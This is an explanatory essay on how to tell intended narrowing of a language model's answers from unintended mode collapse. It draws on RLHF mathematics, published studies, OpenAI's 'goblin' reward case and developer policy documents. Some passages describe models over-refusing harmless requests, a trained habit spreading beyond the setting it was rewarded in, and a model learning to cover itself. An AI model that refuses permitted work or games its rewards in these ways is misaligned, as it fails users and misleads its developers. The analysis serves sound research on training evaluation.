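# Telling intended narrowing of a language model's answers from unintended collapse

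## What it means for a model's answers to narrow, and what can cause it

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Depending on that distribution, someone who sends the same question a hundred times may get a hundred different answers or the same one every time. A model's answers narrow when a later version puts more of the probability on fewer answers.

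*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models eight times each to name a tree in one word. Oak made up 95% of the answers. When American students in around 2004 listed as many trees as they could, they put oak first 31% of the time. The 95% figure pools all the models, so it reflects both how much each model repeats itself and how much the models agree with each other. Comparing two versions of one model requires measuring each version's prompt-conditional diversity, which is how much its answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

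One measure of that spread is the effective number of answers, $e^{H}$ with $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. If ten trees each take a tenth of the answers, the effective number is 10. If oak takes 91% and the other nine take 1% each, it is about 1.6. All ten trees are still in the distribution, but nine are now in its tail of rare but legitimate answers, which most users will never see.

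### The stages that shape the distribution

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces the base model, which continues text in many voices and is not yet much of an assistant. The training that follows is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. Preference tuning pushes it towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rated higher. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well on some signal, such as a correct result in mathematics. Some preference tuning uses reinforcement learning, so the two overlap. A company can also change what users see without changing the model, through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) or filters that block certain inputs and outputs.

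Each training stage can change the distribution of answers. Parikh sampled checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an openly released model, on 96 prompts like "name a tree". The average entropy of its answers was 3.19 in the base model, 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.15 after preference tuning and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. The first drop somewhat overstates the loss of variety, because a base model often fails to answer the question at all.

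### Six causes of a measured fall

If a developer's new model gives less varied answers than the previous model in its lineage (its series of versions), there are six possible explanations.

1. Policy narrowing: the developer meant to remove some answers, on the kinds of request it had in mind. A chatbot stops volunteering which party it favours.
2. Side effect of policy: the intended training also hits requests that the policy was never meant to cover. A model trained against violent requests refuses to explain how to whittle a knife.
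3. Mode collapse: training, and preference tuning in particular, concentrates the answers on a few favourites although others are as good. Nearly every metaphor for time is a river.
4. Model collapse: each version learns partly from text that earlier versions wrote, and rare content fades. A regional word that the first version used now and then never appears in the fourth.
5. Removal of wrong answers: the old version gave 7, 8 or 9 as the number of divisors of 196, and the new one always gives 9.
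6. Artefact of measurement: the score falls although the range of answers has not. The new version puts every answer under the same headings, and the similarity measure picks up the headings.

The terms "mode collapse" and "model collapse" are easily confused. "Mode collapse" was already the standard term for lost variety in generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model, as *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes. *Position* (2025) reviewed 28 prominent publications on model collapse and found eight definitions in use, one of which is sometimes called "mode collapse", as *Context Collapse* (2026) points out. For a model lineage, the useful definition of model collapse is the progressive loss of rare content when models train on the output of earlier models.

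Developers can easily release a model with mode collapse without noticing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that individual collapsed answers score well on the measures developers watch during training, and the lost variety shows only across many answers. Preference tuning is not the only suspected cause. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers already converged strongly after supervised fine-tuning, and traced the pattern to tendencies latent in base models. Collapse also doesn't always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give answers that are too varied for their target.

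Removing wrong answers can lower one measure of diversity while raising another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models wrote programs that were more alike in wording and syntax. When only valid programs were counted, those models produced a greater variety of meanings than the others, mainly because more of their programs were valid. The paper also cites work by Lake and colleagues in which alignment training made separate answers more alike, while each answer grew longer and included more points of view. A test that compares whole answers would show a drop in diversity in that case, even though a user who reads one answer sees more points of view than before.

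Similarity measures can also make answers look narrower than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a much-cited claim that language models converge on the same ideas. The original study had treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so real convergence remained after the correction, but less than there had first appeared to be.

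Serving settings can also make a model's answers look narrower. Parikh tested 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning settings than with reasoning off. A provider that turned reasoning on between two versions could therefore make the new one look narrower without any change in training. Users would in fact get more conventional answers, but comparing the versions wouldn't show what training had removed.

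### When several causes act at once

A measured fall can have more than one of these causes, and the causes can reinforce each other. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete history of one such case. ChatGPT offered users a "Nerdy" personality, and in training OpenAI rewarded the model for a playful style to match. The reward turned out to favour mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

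As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which text written by the model goes back into its training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

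The goblin metaphors came from a combination of a style policy, its side effect outside the intended setting, a reward that strengthened an existing favourite, and a feedback loop through model-written data. OpenAI counted how often one word appeared but did not measure the range of metaphors, so it is unknown how many other images the goblin metaphors replaced.

### What "deliberate" covers

Asking whether a developer narrowed a model deliberately runs together three situations.

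The developer may have intended the narrowing itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is used directly in training them. It states that, by default, Claude should generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, so if such opinions become rare, that is an intended result.

The developer may instead have foreseen an effect without wanting it. The same document makes a few hard constraints absolute, such as never giving serious help to people seeking weapons capable of mass casualties. Askell and colleagues expect this to be a mistake sometimes, and they accept "acting wrongly in a small number of edge cases" for the sake of reliability.

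Or nobody saw the effect coming. OpenAI writes that it favoured creature metaphors "unknowingly".

The goblins still came from a deliberate choice, because OpenAI chose to reward playfulness. A developer chooses training signals such as examples, instructions to raters and rewards, and training turns those signals into a probability for every answer to every prompt. The developer doesn't choose each of those probabilities, so a deliberate change can cause losses that nobody chose. "Deliberate" is therefore a poor label for a whole training run and a better one for a single effect on one kind of request. Askell and colleagues want Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but to refuse when the user adds that the knife is for killing a sister. If one round of safety training made Claude refuse both requests, only the second refusal would be intended.

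The three situations can be hard to tell apart. Askell and colleagues warn that training a model on narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, a rule always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, might teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the user. A developer that has written this down has foreseen the general kind of side effect, but perhaps no particular case of it. It seems fair to call a loss foreseen only if someone anticipated that particular loss.

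Once a developer has measured an unforeseen loss, training the next version the same way becomes a choice. Askell and colleagues wrote of shaping Claude's identity that "even inaction is a kind of action". But if a habit persists from one version to the next, that doesn't prove anyone approved of it. OpenAI, for example, had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin habit.

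### When less variety is right

A narrowing may be good, bad or harmless, whether or not it was intended. A model should give the same total each time it is asked for the same sum, but it should not tell the same story each time it is asked for a story. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) build on the idea of functional diversity, which is whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different. They argue that what counts as a difference depends on the task, and they distinguish eight kinds of task.

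| Kind of task | Example | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Other correct answers |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | Other outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Other methods, same result |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Other solutions |
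| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Other factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other plots, genres, tones |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Other views |

Jain and colleagues tested the scheme against the judgments of eleven annotators who had not seen it and who marked 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Language models that used the scheme to judge the pairs had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority judgment, compared with 0.78 for a general measure of distance in meaning and 0.63 for a count of shared vocabulary. The study was small, drew all its answers from one model and left out mathematics, but it still gives good reason to distrust a single diversity score averaged over different kinds of prompts. On questions with one correct answer, turning up the randomness produced about two different answers in five tries,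 so the added variety consisted of errors.

Dhingra sorts by aim, rather than by task as Jain and colleagues do. If the aim is factual accuracy or safety, the model should be consistent, giving the right date every time and refusing a dangerous request however the user words it. Sameness is a failure when the aim is to be useful and engaging, or to represent people fairly, because a model that always gives the dominant view on contested values leaves out the others.

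A single prompt can have several of these aims. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and the warnings about dangerous doses should not vary, but the answer should offer a range of treatments. An assessor using Jain and colleagues' scheme would probably classify the question as advice and look for different views. Dhingra's scheme is better for a mixed case like this one, because an assessor using it would measure variation in the dose warnings and in the treatments separately.

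Neither framework identifies what caused the narrowing, and Dhingra explicitly does not address origins. Accidental narrowing can remove only errors, while a carefully considered policy can remove something valuable. For example, safety training can reduce cultural variety, which Dhingra describes as one of the conflicts between aims.

### What turns on the diagnosis

If the narrowing is an intended policy, people who dislike it have to argue against the policy. Askell and colleagues expect their document to change in important ways, and they already let businesses that build on Claude switch off some defaults, such as balanced treatment of controversial topics in a product for debate practice. If the narrowing is a side effect of a policy, the developer can keep the policy and retrain the model on where its limits are. Nothing needs fixing if variety fell because wrong answers were removed,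 and if the fall is an artefact of the test, researchers need a better test.

A collapse needs to be repaired, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that further fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to a target, whether the model starts with too little or too much. To repair one collapse, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it could only add an instruction to the prompt.

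Better prompting, the easier remedy, may be enough where a model still gives the alternatives occasionally. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% used a river, but the rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, so there were alternatives for better prompting to bring out. The study had no human answers for comparison, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so this may not have been a collapse.

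A developer has to act against model collapse before training the next version, while choosing the training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes keeping a high enough share of real data in the training set as critical to stability.

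## How training towards preferred answers removes other answers

Policy narrowing, its side effects and much of mode collapse arise from the same mechanism. Post-training raises the probability of some answers to a prompt, and because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, the total probability of the others must fall. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) notes that developers use this training to make undesirable answers rare, but that it can also make legitimate alternatives less likely. The two effects look alike from outside, as a short calculation shows.

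### The reweighting formula

In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a score, called the reward, and the developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If the reward were the only thing being maximized, the best policy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and treats it as a flaw in the standard objective. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from the reference model, the model as it was before this round of training.

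Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the reference model's probability of answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi(y)$ for the new model's probability and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree and grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use the letter for the weight of the penalty instead, so their $\beta$ of 0.1 is a $\beta$ of 10 here.)

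To find the best $\pi$, define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\ln Z\right)$, and putting that into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal result of training is therefore the old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled to add up to one. DPO (direct preference optimisation) does without a reward model and trains on pairs of answers directly, but as Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, explains, its derivation starts from the same optimum. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

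$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

Suppose users ask a chatbot which party it favours. The reference model declines to say 60% of the time and names a particular party 40% of the time, so the odds of declining are 1.5 to 1. The developer rewards declining, and the scaled reward gap $\beta(r(a)-r(b))$ is 3. Training therefore multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20, which raises them to about 30 to 1. The trained model declines about 97% of the time.

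Suppose users ask for a metaphor for time. The reference model offers a river in 60% of its answers and a loom in 40%, and raters prefer the river by the same scaled gap of 3. Training also raises the river's share to 97%. In both cases the effective number of answers falls from 1.96 to 1.15, so a diversity score is the same for both, even though the developer wanted one change and never thought about the other.

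A small difference in reward can produce a gap like that. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two answers that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With a commonly used penalty weight of 0.001, the higher-reward answer is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same formula that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but an answer that comes up once in $10^{43}$ tries will never appear in practice.

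Reweighting can also raise variety. In another of GX-Chen and colleagues' cases, two good answers earn 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one is initially rarer, at odds of roughly 13 to 87. As $\beta$ grows, the two become equally likely at about 7.6, and beyond that the better answer is more likely. At a $\beta$ of about 15, the odds are reversed but the effective number of answers is back where it began, so a diversity score can be unchanged even when the most likely answer has changed.

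### Answers that earn the same reward

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so their relative odds stay the same for any value of $\beta$. This is usually the case for correct answers in mathematics training, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a model reaches the right result by algebra fifteen times as often as by geometry, the optimum keeps that ratio and takes probability only from the wrong answers. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this training therefore never promotes the rarer correct method over the more common one.

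Real training runs don't reliably preserve the starting odds between equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either a 1 or a 2, and rewarded both equally. According to the formula, the model should have kept its starting odds. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start.

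*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the first sum in $J$, the expected reward. This sum weights each answer by how often the model gives it. The paper argues that this weighting pushes the model towards collapse and that the penalty only opposes this push. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, so that common answers lose their advantage.

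*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different explanation. The ideal distribution contains all the correct answers in their old proportions, but a network may be unable to represent it exactly, so training produces an approximation. If the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak enough, any gain in correctness outweighs staying close to that model. A model that repeats a few safe answers can then score better than a more varied one that makes more mistakes. This seems a poor explanation for the 1-or-2 experiment, since a network can easily represent a choice between two digits, but it may well apply to proofs or long programs.

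### How a policy enters training

A developer who wants a model to refuse certain requests or write in a certain style has to express this as demonstrations, preference pairs or rewards.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made the demonstrations for GPT-5. Each safety prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with a written specification of what counts as unsafe. OpenAI gave a reasoning model the prompt and the specification, recorded its reasoning and answer, and had another model discard unsafe answers. It then trained GPT-5 on the remaining demonstrations, leaving the specification out of the prompt. Depending on the request, the demonstration was a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that offered alternatives. This kind of supervised fine-tuning uses no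 reward or penalty. As Dierking and colleagues note, if a prompt has one target answer, the optimum gives that answer a probability of one.

Developers can use preference pairs to train a model to refuse harmful requests rather than comply, or to answer plainly rather than pompously. Raters follow written instructions and use their own judgment where the instructions don't cover a case. Their judgment can train in details that aren't part of the developer's policy, even when that policy is clear. For example, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters, when ranking answers to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which was no use to people elsewhere.

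Mu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, put the policy into the reward instead. They broke it down into short statements about an answer, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum is added to the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

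The reward favours a short refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or compliance, depending on the category of the request. Style rules and refusal rules work the same way in the reweighting formula, where each statement that is definitely true of an answer multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{\beta w_i}$.

Yuan and colleagues describe a reward for GPT-5 that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets zero however helpful it is, while a safe outline keeps its helpfulness score. Older refusal training replaced detailed answers with apologies, but this reward can replace them with vaguer answers. An assessor who counts only refusals will therefore miss some of the narrowing that OpenAI intended.

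Developers also choose which prompts to train on. A style rule may cover every prompt or only one product setting. Mu and colleagues used 6,700 conversations, including ordinary requests and borderline ones, such as classifying a harmful text, to keep the model from refusing requests it should comply with. Training with their rules scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings.

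The formula treats each prompt separately, but a single network answers all of them, so training on one prompt can have side effects on the answers to others. OpenAI rewarded mentions of creatures only under the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that reinforcement learning "does not guarantee that learned behaviors stay neatly scoped" to the condition in which they were trained. The effects of Dierking and colleagues' one-sided value training also spread to topics they had left out.

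Whether a model refuses can also depend on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues used two wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the blunter one. Someone who tests only one wording per request can easily misjudge which requests a refusal policy covers.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

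Preference data can also narrow answers that no policy mentions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text because people find familiar and predictable things easier to process, and tend to take that ease for quality. They model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

plus noise, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\pi_0$ is the base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters give extra credit for typicality. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula gives

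$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)},\qquad \gamma=1+\alpha\beta$$

Among answers of equal true quality, training raises their old probabilities to a power greater than one, so the most common answer becomes more likely relative to all the others.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The more predictable answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models they used to measure typicality. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 10, $\gamma$ would be 6.7, and a river that started with a 60% probability against a loom would end with 94%, even if raters thought the two equally good.

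That last figure is only an illustration, because the estimate uses helpfulness ratings and probabilities averaged per token, either of which may be on a different scale from the one a real reward model uses. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects good judgment rather than bias. Still, the effect is large enough, and the psychology familiar enough, that typicality bias is a plausible cause wherever many answers are about equally good.

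Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. A collapsed model still gives its most likely response, but the most likely response to this request is a range of jokes. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests. When a preference-tuned 70-billion-parameter model wrote poems, the method kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests.

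Most of the variety gained from verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, may come from asking for several answers at once. Human judges rated the dissimilarity of pairs of jokes on a four-point scale. The ratings were 1.83 when the model wrote the jokes one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers. On simple questions, with 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached a coverage of 92.8% and a version with probabilities reached 87.2%. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Even when such a prompt does restore variety, this isn't evidence that typicality bias in particular caused the collapse,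 because the prompt could work whatever the cause.

### Raters who disagree

Developers usually pool the judgments of many raters, and a reward model turns a split between raters into a difference in reward between answers. In the standard model of paired choices, if a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the difference is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The reweighting formula then multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate that with an 80 to 20 split and a $\beta$ of 10, two answers that were equally likely before training end up with probabilities of 99.9999% and 0.0001%.

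Slocum and colleagues expect the same to happen with trivial preferences, so that even a rater's slight preference for one of two synonyms helps to remove the other. The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$, which they put at 10 to 100 in practice. A split of 51 to 49 becomes 60 to 40 when $\beta$ is 10 and 98 to 2 when it is 100.

They trace the problem to the penalty, which both holds the model close to the reference model and keeps its answers varied. Weakening the penalty to gain reward weakens both effects. They gave variety its own weight and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard set of preferences. Its stories were more varied than those of a model trained with DPO on the same data, and its quality fell less than the DPO model's when they made sampling more random. Since both models were trained on the same preferences, the objective must account for part of the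 lost variety.

Some exaggeration of the majority is useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise, which a majority vote filters out. But the formula treats the 20% the same way whether they were careless or held a different view.

A rare answer can disappear even when most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a perfect reward model doesn't prevent this, because the trained model's odds still depend on the reference model's odds. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 99 times as often as another, and 60% of raters prefer the rare one. At a $\beta$ of 1, the trained model still gives the common answer 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this preference collapse. In two small models,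 they found that when the reference model wrote two answers to a prompt, it often gave nearly all of their combined probability to one, while the reward model was more evenly divided. But they compared whole texts, and a long text is generally far less probable than a short one, so the lopsided odds may reflect a difference in length rather than in how often the model expresses each opinion.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* defends RLHF against a related charge, that it can serve a divided population exponentially badly. The paper attributes the worst losses to a mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the reference model gives. But this defence concerns users' average satisfaction, which can be high even when the model gives everyone the same answer.

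### Whether the objective favours few answers by design

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the formula that the optimum itself puts almost all the probability on one kind of answer when the penalty is weak and rewards differ, or when rewards are equal and the starting odds are lopsided. In these cases, successful training produces collapse, and better data or more computing power won't prevent it.

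In their own experiments, standard training did not measurably reduce the number of different answers, perhaps because it stopped long before it reached the collapsed optimum. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with two standard methods and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after it, depending on the method, a difference within the margin of error. Variety of wording went up, and a measure of variety in meaning went down slightly. When they changed the reward so that good but rare answers got a bonus just large enough to cancel their low starting odds, the count rose to as much as 4.62. The collapse is therefore a property of one common training objective, and developers can use a different one.

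### The pattern each source should leave

The rewards share the same mathematics but differ in where they apply and what they favour, so they lead to different predictions about which prompts lose variety and what the model gives instead.

| Source | Prompts that should narrow | What should replace the missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or safety training | Requests in the policy's categories | A refusal, or a general answer without the details |
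| Side effect of that training | Harmless requests that resemble them | The same refusal or caution |
| Style rule | All prompts, or one product setting | Similar content in a prescribed form |
| Typicality bias | Questions on any topic with many good answers | The answer that was already commonest |
| Pooled majorities | Questions on which raters disagree | The majority's answer |
| Equal rewards | Tasks with several correct solutions | The solution that was already commonest |

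Some of these patterns overlap. A style rule can affect every topic, so a change that appears everywhere may still be deliberate. Training on pooled majority preferences can narrow answers mainly on political and moral questions, where an outsider would suspect a policy. A switch to refusal is better evidence of safety training than a favourite answer is, but it doesn't show that the developer wanted the model to refuse that particular question.

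Other cases are more clearly unintended. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes models that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme and cannot produce random numbers, and it is hard to think of a policy that would require either. Knowing how common the now-dominant answer was in the base model also helps identify the cause. If it was already the most common answer, typicality bias or a broken tie can explain its rise. If it was rare, as goblin metaphors presumably were, neither can, and the more likely cause is a reward or a set of examples that favoured it.

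## Establishing what the developer meant to change

No score computed from a model's answers can settle whether the developer wanted it to refuse a particular question. The evidence for that is mostly in written sources such as rulebooks, release notes, test reports and laws. An assessor should collect these before looking at any diversity score, because policy documents are so broad that someone who already knows which answers have disappeared can usually find a sentence that seems to call for their removal. A correct prediction of which answers would disappear is stronger evidence if it was written down beforehand, because it could have turned out wrong.

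Each entry in the record needs the exact wording, the publication date, the model or product it covers and an archived copy, because companies edit these pages.

### What each kind of document can establish

The most useful document is a model specification, in which a developer describes how it wants its models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications but have little independent guidance for writing them, so the documents differ a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's specification with Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which emphasizes character and virtue. An assessor can turn a rule into test prompts almost directly, but can predict fewer individual answers from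 a description of good character, because it leaves more to the model's judgment. Anthropic's constitution does support some firm predictions, such as that the model will by default not offer unsolicited political opinions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, is partly a description and partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI says the models may depart from it because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches the opposite, cannot cover every situation, or generalises in ways nobody intended. A sentence in the Spec is therefore evidence that OpenAI wanted a behaviour, but not that training produced it. OpenAI also leaves some internal policy distinctions out of the Spec, so a narrowing that the Spec doesn't mention may still be deliberate.

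The same document states unusually directly that OpenAI wants some narrowing. It explains that specific policies replace many separate judgment calls with guidance that "reduces variation across similar prompts". More uniform answers close to a policy's boundary may be what the policy was meant to produce.

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | What the developer wanted at a given date | Whether training achieved it |
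| System card | What the developer had measured by the release | Effects it did not test |
| Release notes | When a product changed | Often the reason, nearly always the size |
| System prompt | The standing instructions in force | Changes made by training |
| Usage policy | What customers may do with the model | How the model should answer |
| Law | A duty that the developer is under | How the developer carries it out |

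A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model about its tests and safeguards, is the best evidence on whether the developer foresaw a loss. If the card reports more refusals of harmless questions, the developer knew about them by the release, whether or not it had intended them. Usage policies are much weaker evidence, because they are rules for the product's users. A ban on running scams with a chatbot doesn't imply that the chatbot should refuse to explain how scams work.

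Release notes help date small changes of style. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May reduced answers that were too long or full of bullet points. If the model's closing lines or layouts became less varied after those dates, OpenAI probably intended the change, but neither note would explain a loss of metaphors.

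Some release notes also identify users whose model did not change, whom the assessor can use as a comparison group. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's answers in Chat more concise and less flattering for free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who had not signed in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, according to the text reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. If answers narrowed on that date for free users but not for Pro subscribers, the update is the most likely cause, whereas equal narrowing in both groups would need another explanation.

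System prompts deserve a separate entry because a company can change them overnight. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, which it labelled a system prompt update. An assessor can check such a change by sending the same questions through the API, which lets software developers supply their own instructions. If the narrowing disappears there, the product's prompt is more likely to be the cause than the model's training.

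Developers occasionally record accidents in release notes too. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in two settings because users preferred faster answers. The same update shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. Anyone who used that setting to compare two versions of ChatGPT in late January was comparing different amounts of reasoning as well as different models. Since Parikh found that reasoning settings affect how conventional a model's answers are, the comparison could easily have given the wrong result.

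### How OpenAI's rulebook changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often. The main changes since the start of 2025 lead to quite different predictions.

| Date | Change to the Spec | Answers that should change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More weight on intellectual freedom | Fewer refusals on contested topics |
| 12 September 2025 | "Safe completion" becomes the refusal style | Fewer flat refusals, more partial answers |
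| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | Less support for ungrounded beliefs |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | No violent or sexualised role play with teenagers |
| 18 August 2026 | Guidance on false premises; outdated rules removed | More consistent handling of mistaken questions |
| 29 October 2026 | Five core values; most style rules dropped | Little that is specific |

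A developer may change a model's intended behavior before updating the Spec. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with safe completions, which give as much help as is safe instead of refusing outright, but did not add them to the Spec until five weeks later. An assessor who relied only on the Spec in force at the release would have classed GPT-5's vaguer answers on dangerous topics as unintended. The assessor would have avoided this mistake by also reading GPT-5's system card, which described the move away from explicit refusals.

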